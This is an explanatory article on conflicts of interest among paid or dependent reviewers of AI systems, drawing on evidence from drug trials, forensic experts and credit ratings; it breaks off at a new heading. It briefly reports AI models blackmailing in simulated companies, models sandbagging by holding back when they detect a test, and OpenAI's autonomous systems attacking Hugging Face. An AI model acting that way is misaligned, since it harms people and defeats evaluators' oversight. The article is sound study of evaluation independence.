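# When evaluators are paid by the evaluated: intern, contractor and academic reviewers of AI systems

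## Who reviews AI systems for their developers, and what ties them to the developer

Companies that build large AI models test them before and after release to learn what a model can do, how it misbehaves and whether its safeguards hold. They do most of this testing themselves and leave the rest to early-career researchers on short placements, hired testers, university groups and small organizations that evaluate AI systems for a living. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) lists release decisions, the choice of safeguards and the next round of safety training among the things such tests inform. Lawmakers have also begun to require outside review. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its rules.

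Many of these outsiders depend in some way on the company whose product they judge. The developer is the company that builds the AI system under review. A reviewer is anyone who assesses that system or the developer's claims about its safety. A third-party evaluator is a reviewer who works for an organization other than the developer, but who may still depend on the developer in other ways. A conflict of interest is a tie that gives the reviewer a reason to prefer one finding, whether or not it changes the finding. Such a tie puts the reviewer's candor at risk. Candor means reporting what one found, including what the developer would rather not hear, at the strength the evidence supports.

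### Four kinds of reviewer

Interns and fellows spend a few months on a safety question, supervised by one of the developer's researchers. Anthropic has hosted more than 200 fellows since early 2025, for four months at a time. Its mentors propose projects, and the fellows choose among them and shape them. The developer pays the fellows and funds their work; Anthropic has advertised a stipend of $3,850 a week plus about $15,000 a month for computing. OpenAI (2026) launched a similar pilot fellowship, which requires a paper, benchmark or dataset by the end. OpenAI's fellows get no access to internal systems and Anthropic's work mostly with public models and tools, so they seldom evaluate a model before its release. Their results can still be unwelcome to developers. For example, one group of Anthropic fellows put 16 leading models from several developers into simulated companies and recorded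 harmful behavior, including blackmail. The placement ends on a fixed date, and the developer alone decides whether to offer a job afterward.

Contract testers are specialists whom a developer hires by the job, mainly for red-teaming, which means trying to make a system fail or misbehave to find its weaknesses. OpenAI pays members of its Red Teaming Network for the projects they take part in. It calls on them according to their expertise, not for every model, and a member may work as little as five to ten hours a year. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a related job, in which a panel of experts tried their own biological scenarios on a model that answers any request, harmful or not, and scored how much it would help a novice. A developer doesn't have to dismiss a contract tester, because it can simply stop offering them work.

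Academics usually keep their university salary and take a grant from the developer, or free credits that cover the usual fees for running its models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) classifies such support by who can cut it off. It counts a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control while the grant runs, but a provider's credits as only partly so, because the provider can withdraw them at its discretion. The paper examines twelve African evaluation projects and the roles of ten member institutes in international joint tests. Evaluators who designed a test without controlling the computing and model access behind it never reached more than partial independence. This result follows partly from the definition, since the paper treats secure resources as a condition of independence, but it is still worth asking who can cut off the support in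 any university partnership.

Evaluation organizations employ people full time to test models or to check a developer's safety argument. Two of the best known are METR, which measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, and Apollo Research, which looks for deception and scheming. OpenAI offers payment or credits to all its outside assessors, and some decline. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers, those with the most capable models. A developer that funds an organization can stop paying when the contract runs out. A developer can also withdraw access to its unreleased models, which ends the work even if someone else is paying for it. A few organizations now supply embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer under their own agreements. In principle, embedded evaluators have nearly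 the same access as employees, but a developer may grant them much less.

### How much of the testing comes from outside

The best public evidence of who reviews AI systems and what ties them to developers is the system card, a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, testing and safeguards. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), examines 75 public cards. The researchers listed all 519 evaluations that the cards cite and matched each one to the evaluator and then to the evaluator's funders.

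Developers carried out 68% of the evaluations themselves. Others carried out about 166, or a little over two per card. The same outside evaluators appear repeatedly on cards from different developers, and in some cases a developer funds an evaluator that helps assess its models. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders supports the outside evaluators, and this funding is significantly more concentrated than it would be if allocated by chance.

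Funders and developers do overlap, but a map of funding cannot show how this affects the findings. The map also includes only what evaluators and funders disclose, so undisclosed payments make the overlap look smaller than it is. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that system cards sometimes mention outside evaluators only in general terms and sometimes leave them unnamed, which may make the outside share look smaller too. Developers write their own system cards, so the 519 evaluations are the ones they chose to cite.

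### Money, jobs and access

Money is the most obvious of the three main ties between reviewers and developers, and it includes stipends, fees, grants and credits. The worry is mostly about future payments. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that an organization that depends on continuing demand from the companies it evaluates has an incentive to produce favorable assessments and stay on good terms with them.

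The prospect of a job can tie individual reviewers to a developer. More than 35% of Anthropic's past fellows later joined the company full time. That figure doesn't show that anyone softened a result, and a program that trains safety researchers would be expected to supply the company's own safety teams. But it does mean that a fellow who wants such a job has a realistic chance of getting one, and knows whose opinion the company will ask for. Staff also move from developers to evaluators; Curi reported that an Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, charted such connections among developers, charities and evaluation organizations, and argued that independence depends on whether a reasonable outsider would trust the result, whatever the people involved intend. His chart documents links but doesn't compare what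 well-connected and unconnected evaluators found, so it is better evidence about whether outsiders would trust the results than about whether the results are biased.

Access dependence means needing the developer's continued permission to see the models, data or staff that an evaluator's work requires. Brundage and colleagues describe developers' participation in outside assessment as voluntary, with evaluators relying on their goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. An organization that refuses all money from developers, as METR says it does, still cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access.

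### Five points where a tie can act

A reviewer with ties to the developer can favor it without writing anything false, because a review involves many judgment calls and most of them don't appear in the finished report.

The first decision in a review is which question to ask, and the developer often makes it. OpenAI's safety framework provides for third-party testing of a model's dangerous capabilities if OpenAI decides that a release warrants it; *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the framework 25% for its commitments on third-party replication. In September 2026 the company went further and published four areas and seven principles that it wants outside assessors to follow (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts the freedom to choose which risks to test as part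 of independence. Brundage and colleagues explain that without this freedom, a reviewer can correctly establish that the flagship model is under good control while a riskier system goes unexamined, since a developer runs many models at once, including internal ones with wider permissions than the public product.

OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* lists the choices that go into one of its testing campaigns: the scope, the testers, the models they can access and the format of their reports. Each choice can make a test easier or harder to pass. For example, a tester who sees only the version with safeguards switched on learns little about what the model could do without them, which is why OpenAI gave some of its biology and cybersecurity assessors both versions. The result also depends on how hard the tester tries. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers,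 notes that models can be surprisingly sensitive to small changes in a prompt. A red-teamer who would be content to find nothing can stop after twenty failed attempts and report them accurately, even though a slightly different prompt might have worked.

A model may fail a hacking task because it lacks the skill, because a tool in the test environment was broken, or because it detected the test and held back, which evaluators call sandbagging. The evidence may fit all three explanations. Reviewers are naturally tempted to check a success for errors in the setup but report a failure without the same scrutiny, because failure is the welcome result. The Frontier Model Forum lists treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence among the common flaws in safety reasoning. OpenAI recommends that a report state which claim the test was meant to check and what evidence there is that the result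 is valid. A reader who has both can at least dispute the interpretation.

Wording can also change a finding. "The model did not complete the attack in our tests" and "the model cannot carry out such attacks" may rest on the same data, but the second claims more than the data show. Subtler changes are harder to catch, such as calling a "serious weakness" an "area for improvement" or moving a caveat from the summary to an appendix. Many readers see only the developer's summary of the review in the system card. Brundage and colleagues observe that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether anyone softened or withheld a negative finding.

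Finally, a developer may hold a publication veto, the right to stop a report from appearing at all. OpenAI's published contract excerpts require assessors to submit their work for written approval before publication, and the company gives confidentiality and factual accuracy as its reasons. METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular have all published work after such a review, so OpenAI does not use approval to suppress everything awkward. But readers can't tell how many reports were refused. The need for approval can also influence what reviewers write in their drafts, because they want the report to be published.

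### What a critical finding costs the reviewer

The strength of a tie can be put as a rough number:

expected loss from a critical finding = (chance of renewal after a favorable report − chance of renewal after a critical one) × value of what is renewed

"Renewal" covers whatever the reviewer hopes to keep or get next, such as another contract, a job offer, another year of credits or access to the next model. The chances of renewal are the reviewer's own estimates, because even a groundless fear can affect a draft.

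Suppose, with invented figures, that a small evaluation organization has a contract worth $500,000 a year. Its director estimates a 90% chance of renewal after a favorable report and a 60% chance after a critical one. A critical report would therefore reduce the organization's expected income from renewal by (0.90 − 0.60) × $500,000, or $150,000. If the contract required the renewal decision to be made before the review began, and the chance of renewal were 90% whatever the report concluded, that loss would be zero, and the organization would still earn the same fee.

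The size of a payment matters less than its link to the verdict. OpenAI states that it never makes payment contingent on the results of an assessment. That rules out contingent payment (pay or another reward that depends on what the review concludes) for the current job, but it leaves open who gets the next one, and the formula applies there. The formula also applies to unpaid reviewers. An organization that takes no fee has its access up for renewal, and that access is worth whatever the organization would lose in grants, staff and reputation without it.

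The number measures pressure, and people resist pressure to different degrees. It also leaves out the incentives to be candid. An evaluator known for blunt reports may attract donors, and one who misses a danger that later becomes public may never recover. It is less certain how much a critical finding achieves. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, gathered 1,120 findings from 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations. Of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, 154 had no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding. Companies may have fixed some of those problems without saying so. Even so, reviewers often can't see what a harsh report achieved, though they can fairly easily imagine how it might hurt them.

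### What reviewers without ties can miss

Having only people with no connection to a developer review its systems is a problem because such people may see very little. Thurnherr and colleagues worry about financial dependence, but they also say that much of the expertise and data needed to develop evaluations is in the private sector. Curi reported that AI companies and safety officials offered a similar defense, saying that the field has always been small and that people from frontier developers are well suited to judge what models can do.

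Access is the harder problem. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators get only the access an ordinary user has, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that most third-party evaluations have not reached developers' live internal systems. Outsiders also can't run some tests for practical reasons. OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous its openly released model gpt-oss could become if someone retrained it for harm. It did the retraining itself, because few organizations beyond the big developers have the equipment, and asked outsiders to review its methods. Their comments changed the final procedure.

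Reviewers may also need access before a model is finished. In 2026 OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the finished model shortly before release could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo was moving into embedded work when it wrote this, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the point about timing holds regardless. Other facts, such as where the training data came from, never show up in a model's answers, and developers don't always disclose what only they know. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 release reports from developers with 248 third-party sources and found the developers' own reporting on social impacts sparse and often superficial.

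A reviewer who wants more access will therefore usually have to accept some tie to the developer, though the tie doesn't guarantee that access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that OpenAI's first embedded assessors had narrow access and couldn't see the company's internal messages.

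## How much payment changes findings: evidence from industry-funded research

Drug companies pay for many of the clinical trials of their own drugs, and most trial reports name the funder. Researchers have used this information to compare the findings of sponsored and independent trials for about 25 years. AI evaluation has no comparable record, so estimates of how much payment changes findings have to come mostly from medicine and from experiments on people paid for expert opinions.

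### Sponsored drug trials

The standard summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues for Cochrane, an organization that produces systematic reviews of medical research. It gathered 75 papers, each comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, the papers together cover more than 8,000 trials.

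Sponsored studies reported favorable results on how well the product worked 1.27 times as often as other studies (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and they reached favorable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). These figures are risk ratios, meaning the share of sponsored studies with a favorable outcome divided by the share of other studies with one. If 50 of every 100 other studies reached a favorable conclusion, a ratio of 1.34 would mean that 67 of every 100 sponsored studies did, with a range of about 60 to 76 based on the confidence interval. If only 30 of every 100 other studies did, the figure for sponsored studies would be about 40.

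The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions, which had the larger ratio. They also found a sign that some of the slant enters when people write up a study. Conclusions agreed with the study's own results less often in sponsored studies than in others (ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.98), though only six papers had looked at this.

Poor methods don't explain the gap, because sponsored studies did as well as the others on the standard checks for bias, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments and whether they lost track of any. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which keeps people in a trial from knowing who gets which treatment. Cochrane concluded that there is an industry bias that the standard checks can't detect. Someone who judges a sponsored AI evaluation by its methods section could miss a slant in the same way.

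The review has much less evidence on harms. Only four papers compared how sponsored and independent studies reported them, and the resulting ratio of 1.37 has an interval from 0.64 to 2.93, which is compatible with a large effect in either direction. This limits how well the review applies to AI, since outside evaluators mostly look for dangers rather than benefits.

### Whether sponsors simply back winners

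These ratios don't prove that money changed a finding. A company might pay mainly for trials of drugs it already has good reason to expect will work, or choose weak drugs to compare them with. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, found that drug companies do both, then tested whether sponsorship still had an effect after she removed these differences.

Oostrom compared trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics in which different funders had tested the same drugs against each other. For example, Wyeth paid for 14 trials comparing its antidepressant Effexor with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Across all the trials she compared, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its own manufacturer or marketer sponsored the trial. It was the most effective drug in the trial about 67% of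 the time with that sponsorship and 39% of the time without it.

Better resources are another possible explanation. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for writing trial protocols, cites a median cost of $21.4 million for a late-stage industry trial and a mean of about £1.3 million for trials funded by Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research. A bigger trial is more likely to detect a real benefit, so rich sponsors could get more favorable results without any bias. But the effect of sponsorship hardly changed when Oostrom adjusted for the number of patients, their characteristics, the dose and the trial's length, though she couldn't adjust for features that nobody recorded.

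Most of the effect arose because trials were more likely to be published when the sponsor's drug did well. The effect shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials to her data. It was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to publish only trials that had been registered in advance. Other research practices were changing in the same years, so registration may not explain the whole decline. Her results show how a body of evidence can mislead even if each trial is honest. The same would happen in AI if developers cited only the reassuring evaluations in their system cards, even if every evaluator reported accurately.

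Some comparisons of similar trials find a much smaller effect than Cochrane's ratios suggest. Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023), in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, combined eight earlier studies covering 2,725 trials. They compared the estimated benefit in commercially funded trials with that in other trials of similar treatments. A result of 1 means no difference, and a result below 1 means a larger estimated benefit in the commercial trials. The overall result was 0.95, with an interval of 0.85 to 1.06, so the difference was not statistically significant.

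The results differed when the researchers divided the studies by what each had examined. Studies of commercial funding itself gave 1.06 (0.95 to 1.17), which is no exaggeration. Studies of trials in which the funder was at high risk of having influenced the work gave 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97), an average exaggeration of 12%. The researchers had planned this split in advance, but it rests on few studies, and they asked for others to confirm it. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials* (Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues) describes a larger project with data on 4,936 trials. A preliminary analysis of about a fifth of them gave 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96) for commercial funding.

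These numbers conflict less than they seem to, because Cochrane counted how often a study favored its sponsor, whereas Nejstgaard and colleagues measured how much larger the estimated benefit was. A modest increase in the estimate can make many borderline results favorable. For someone planning an AI review, the distinction between funding a study and influencing it is the more useful finding, if it holds up. It suggests that a developer that only pays for the review is less of a concern than one that also sets the scope, supplies the tools and approves the text.

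The most cited trials fit that reading. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials* reports that, among trials from 2019 to 2022, results favored the sponsor in 279 of the 303 funded by industry alone (92%) and 85 of the 106 that industry co-funded (80%). This difference can't confirm the reading, because companies may well keep their most promising products for trials they fund alone.

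### Experts who scored the same files

Drug trials involve hundreds of people and years of work, so they show little about how a client affects one reviewer's judgment. An experiment with expert witnesses tested this more directly. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess how dangerous a set of sex offenders were. The experts believed this was a real consulting job.

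Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes the study's setup. The researchers first trained the experts to use two well-known scoring tools. About three weeks later, the experts met a retired lawyer, who told half of them he worked for the prosecution and the other half he worked for the defense. He talked to them for 15 minutes about the case from that side's point of view. He also hinted at more work if the consultation went well, according to *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe* (2013), a blog summary of the study. Then all the experts scored the same files, for about $400 each.

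Scoring the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised takes a good deal of judgment, since the expert has to decide such things as whether an offender is "glib" or superficially charming. Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution scored the three main offenders about three points higher on it than experts who thought they were working for the defense. The other tool, the Static-99R, estimates the chance that someone will reoffend and is more standardized. *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (Short, 2024) gives effect sizes of 0.55 to 0.85 for the significant gaps on the checklist and 0.14 to 0.42 for the gaps on the Static-99R. According to the blog summary, the Static-99R gap was statistically significant for only one of the four offenders.

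The effect size *d* is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. If scores follow a bell curve, *d* = 0.85 means that a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defense expert about 73 times in 100. The figure would be 54 at *d* = 0.14 and 50 without bias. The researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defense expert, as a trial might. In 29% of the pairs, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher on the checklist. Ordinary disagreement would produce such a gap in fewer than 3% of pairs.

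A similar contrast exists in AI testing. A program can mark a multiple-choice test, but a red-teamer has to judge how serious a failure is, which gives the client more chance to influence the rating. Structured scoring doesn't remove that influence entirely, because someone still has to report the score. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* summarizes a study of how evaluators present results from the more standardized tool. Defense evaluators preferred to give the five-year reoffending rate and stress uncertainty, while prosecution evaluators preferred the ten-year rate and comparisons with high-risk groups. All of these are legitimate ways to report the same score. An AI evaluator can similarly choose to report how often an attack works on the first try or within ten tries.

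The experiment is a limited measure of what payment does. Both groups earned the same fee but had different clients, and each heard a short pep talk from its client's lawyer. There was no neutral group, so it's unclear from the scores which side had moved away from an accurate assessment, or whether both had. The researchers also said in the Association for Psychological Science release *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* that not every expert scored in a biased way. On the other hand, the pressure was mild. Short points out that experts in real cases spend far more time with the lawyers who hire them and often receive different information from each side.

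Clients also choose their experts, which can slant findings even if nobody is influenced. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014) explain in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* that they assigned experts at random to rule this out, but it remains possible in real cases. An earlier field study of 23 Texas trials, which Short also describes, found a gap of 1.03 on the checklist, larger than any in the experiment. The choice of experts may explain part of the difference between the two studies' results, though the offenders and experts also differed.

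Experts also choose which clients to work for. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists which side's requests they would accept in death-penalty cases. Eighteen would work for the defense but not the prosecution, and none would do the reverse. On a nine-point scale of support for the death penalty, those 18 averaged 2.04, compared with 3.33 among those who would work for anyone. A developer that picks its own testers could likewise get mild reports simply because people who expect to find serious problems prefer to work elsewhere or are never asked.

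More recent work suggests that a client can influence which evidence experts emphasize without measurably changing their verdict. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to judge whether a child's allegation of abuse was credible. The participants acted as experts for the defense, the child's side or the court. Their credibility ratings didn't differ significantly, but those working for the defense put more emphasis on evidence against the allegation than those working for the child's side. The participants earned a voucher worth a few euros, so the study is a weak test of how a valuable client might influence experts.

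### Bias without dishonesty

An expert who gives an offender a high risk score despite believing the risk is low is corrupt. If the expert has come to believe the score, the expert is biased but sincere. The score is equally wrong in both cases, but preventing it takes different measures, because threats of punishment can deter someone who knows a report is false but have much less effect on someone who thinks it is true.

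The forensic experts seem mostly to have been sincere. In follow-up surveys, Murrie and Boccaccini found that experts knew about this kind of bias in general but often had a "blind spot" about their own. When Murrie asked who was most at risk, people in public service named private practitioners, older experts named younger ones, and newcomers named experienced ones, according to Pacific Standard. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* notes that experts in surveys suggest willpower and introspection as ways to correct biased thinking.

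Experiments on lawsuits show how such a bias can form. In the 1990s Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people the same file about a motorcycle accident. One person played the injured plaintiff and the other the defendant. Both could earn money by accurately predicting what a judge would award, yet the plaintiffs predicted higher awards than the defendants did. The gap was much smaller when people learned their side only after reading the file. Having a stake in the case had affected how people read the evidence, which is hard to undo later by asking them to be fair.

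Max Bazerman, Loewenstein and Don Moore found something similar among professional auditors, the accountants who check companies' books. When asked to judge a set of ambiguous accounts, auditors who imagined that the company had hired them were more likely to approve its accounts than those who imagined working for an outside party. The client was hypothetical and paid no fee. Real auditors have a fee to lose, but they also have a license and a reputation to protect, so the experiment is better evidence of how easily the bias arises than of how large it is in practice.

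Attempts to reason people out of the bias have had little success. Short gave some participants a statement of an expert witness's duty to be impartial, and it didn't reduce the bias, though with only 38 participants her experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Otzipka and Volbert had half of their participants use a structured method from intelligence work, in which an analyst lists competing explanations and checks each piece of evidence against all of them. The method made no significant difference to which evidence they stressed. The lawsuit experiment suggests it would be more practical to have reviewers score an AI system's outputs before they learn whose system it is or who is paying. This is feasible when reviewers are given a set of transcripts, but hardly when they work inside the developer.

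Reviewers can also favor their own work. *Is There an Allegiance Effect for Assessment Instruments?* looked at studies of three tools for predicting violence and sexual offending. The tools' scores correlated with later offending at 0.37 in studies by the tools' own authors and at 0.28 in studies by independent researchers. The gap may exist because the authors used their tools more skillfully. But an evaluation group that wrote a test and built its reputation on it has a similar reason to find that the test works, even if no developer pays it.

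### When people disclose a conflict

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested that remedy in 2005 by asking people to estimate the value of a jar of coins after a brief look from a distance. Each estimator received a recommendation from an adviser who could examine the jar closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate and others when it was high. Advisers paid for high estimates recommended higher figures, and they went higher still when the estimator knew about their incentive. The estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough, so their estimates were worse with disclosure than without it.

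The researchers suggested that advisers may exaggerate to offset the discounting they expect, and may feel freer to exaggerate once the listener has had fair warning. Either can happen unconsciously. But the game was artificial, because the advisers had no reputation to lose and the estimators had no second opinion and little idea of how much to discount. Readers of an AI evaluation can sometimes compare it with another one. Oostrom cites evidence that doctors trust drug-company trials less, so some professional readers do seem to discount sponsored work. Disclosure doesn't improve the reviewer's judgment, but it is still worth having because readers can't discount for a tie that nobody mentions.

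It also depends on researchers disclosing their ties to industry. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, checked 295 papers on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for authors who had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, taken their money or written papers with their staff. They counted only ties within each journal's disclosure period of three to five years. By that measure, 49% of the papers had a tie to industry (interval 43% to 55%), but a reader could have identified one from the paper itself in only 20%. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

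The definition is broad enough that an author who once wrote a paper with a Google employee counts as tied to industry even in a study of Facebook. But public records also leave a lot out. For journal editors, the researchers could also check CVs, and they found that public sources had shown only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. What is known about AI evaluators' funding could be just as incomplete.

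### Social media and AI research

In the same study, Bak-Coleman and colleagues examined whether researchers with industry ties worked on different topics. They sorted the papers into five topics. If ties were unrelated to topic, about half of the papers in each should have had one. Three topics fit that pattern. Ties were more common in research on how people share misinformation, much of which tests how users respond to false headlines, and less common in research on the dynamics of platforms, which is more likely to uncover harm from the product itself. The researchers couldn't tell whether people had chosen certain questions because of industry money or companies had supported people who were already studying them. They also didn't compare what tied and independent authors found when they studied the same question.

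A company can benefit from this kind of skew without anyone doing bad research. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), another paper led by Bak-Coleman, cites tobacco companies' promotion of research on asbestos as a cause of lung cancer. The research was useful, since asbestos does cause lung cancer, but it also drew attention away from cigarettes. An AI developer could similarly pay generously for studies of how criminals misuse its models and very little for studies of how it trains and uses them itself. Each study might be excellent, so checking its methods would not reveal the skew.

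Industry support tends to go to a few people. Of the 1,210 researchers who wrote the social media papers, only 21% had any tie to industry, and the top tenth accounted for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration. Researchers with many papers in leading journals were especially likely to have ties. If AI evaluation develops the same way, a developer that wants a well-known academic with no industry ties may have few to choose from.

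In AI, researchers have measured how much research industry funds and how often it is cited, but not how the funding affects findings. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) found that the share of AI papers funded by industry rose from less than 2% in 2015 to more than 11% in 2020. Papers at top AI conferences disproportionately cited industry-funded work, and industry-funded papers were more likely to cite each other. This could reflect industry influence, or simply that companies fund strong groups with the computers to do popular work.

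Writing on AI evaluators describes the conflict but doesn't measure its effect. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes outside evaluation as happening on developers' terms. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel about oil company evaluators funded by charities with ties to those companies, and he cites the Cochrane review as a parallel in medicine. The comparison is a fair reason for suspicion, but it doesn't measure the effect in AI evaluation. Companies ran or directly paid for many of the trials in that review. A charity-funded evaluator is at least one step further removed, and the results from Nejstgaard and colleagues suggest that a funder's distance from the work could make a real difference.

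None of these studies isolates the effect of payment on the findings of AI evaluations, and apparently no published study does. Economists have tested payment directly in other fields, for example by changing how pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat were assigned and paid. The forensic experiment would be easier to copy. Researchers could give AI evaluators the same transcripts of a model misbehaving, tell half of them that the developer had hired them and the other half that a regulator had, and compare their ratings of how serious the behavior was. A little over 100 evaluators would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.55, the smallest statistically significant gap on the psychopathy checklist. Detecting a gap of 0.28, the middle of the range for the more standardized tool, would take about 400 evaluators, who could be hard to find in such a small field.

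## Deciding who pays and who picks the reviewer

A developer can pay for a review without choosing the reviewer. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can require a bank or other regulated firm to be reviewed by a "skilled person". Kalkar and colleagues explain that the regulator sometimes appoints the reviewer and sometimes lets the firm do it, but the firm pays either way. Who chooses the reviewer matters at least as much as who pays, because whoever chooses also decides who gets the next job.

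### When the developer pays directly

Having the developer pay the reviewer directly requires no new institution and puts the cost on the company that profits from the system. But a developer who dislikes a report can hire a different reviewer next time.

Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay, have the longest record of being paid by those they evaluate. Investors used to pay for bond ratings. Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of corporate bonds issued from 1971 to 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P to the same bonds. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose to match Moody's. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which saved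 an issuer roughly $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

Higher ratings can still be accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same period and found that agencies charging issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting default, relative to agencies charging investors. One explanation is that issuers share more private information with agencies they hire. A developer might likewise tell more to a firm it has hired than to an outside critic.

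More recent evidence is harder to explain that way. Some loans carry an interest rate that rises when the borrower's credit rating falls, so a downgrade costs the agency's client a known sum. Under a $2.25 billion loan from 2005, Disney would have paid nothing extra if its rating fell from A+ to A, but up to about $225,000 more a year if it fell to A-. In *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, Herpfer and Maturana (2025) followed such borrowers over time and found that agencies were 26% less likely to downgrade a borrower in a given quarter when the cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation higher. The effect was stronger for the agencies' most profitable clients. Among firms with the same rating, those with more to lose from a downgrade were closer to default, which is the opposite of what better information would produce.

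S&P and Moody's settled with the US government over inflated ratings of mortgage securities and recommitted to impartial ratings. Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that the agencies became more willing to impose costly downgrades afterward, at least in this market. A promise of impartiality in an evaluation contract is therefore weak protection if the client can still switch to another evaluator.

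The inflated ratings also hurt the funds that bought the loans more than the banks that made them. The banks charged more when a downgrade would be costly, so they seem to have allowed for the bias, but the funds allowed for it much less. Similarly, people who work with AI evaluators may know how far to trust a paid report, while a member of the public reading a system card probably doesn't.

Charging the users of a rating instead of its subject can create a different bias. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarizes preliminary evidence that raters favor the position of investors who pay them, though less so when the rated company has sophisticated investors. Anyone else who pays for an AI review, such as a charity, an insurer or a ministry, may also prefer a particular result.

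### Anthropic and Accenture

In September 2026 Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business will lead the work, which includes red-teaming, testing safeguards and assessing alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in building evaluation capacity over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although it said that pooled or government funding would be better, because neither exists yet.

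Accenture's other business with Anthropic may create a larger conflict of interest than the evaluation fee. Stanciuc noted that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In December 2025 the two companies set up a joint business group, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). A harsh report could put that business at risk even if the evaluation contract were secure. But Accenture has many other clients, so it could survive losing the evaluation contract more easily than a small nonprofit could.

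Financial auditing has had trouble with similar combinations. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars US auditors from selling certain other services to companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar rule to stop AI evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. That rule alone wouldn't be enough in Accenture's case, because much of its tie to Anthropic comes from using Claude and helping other businesses adopt it.

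### Refusing the developer's money

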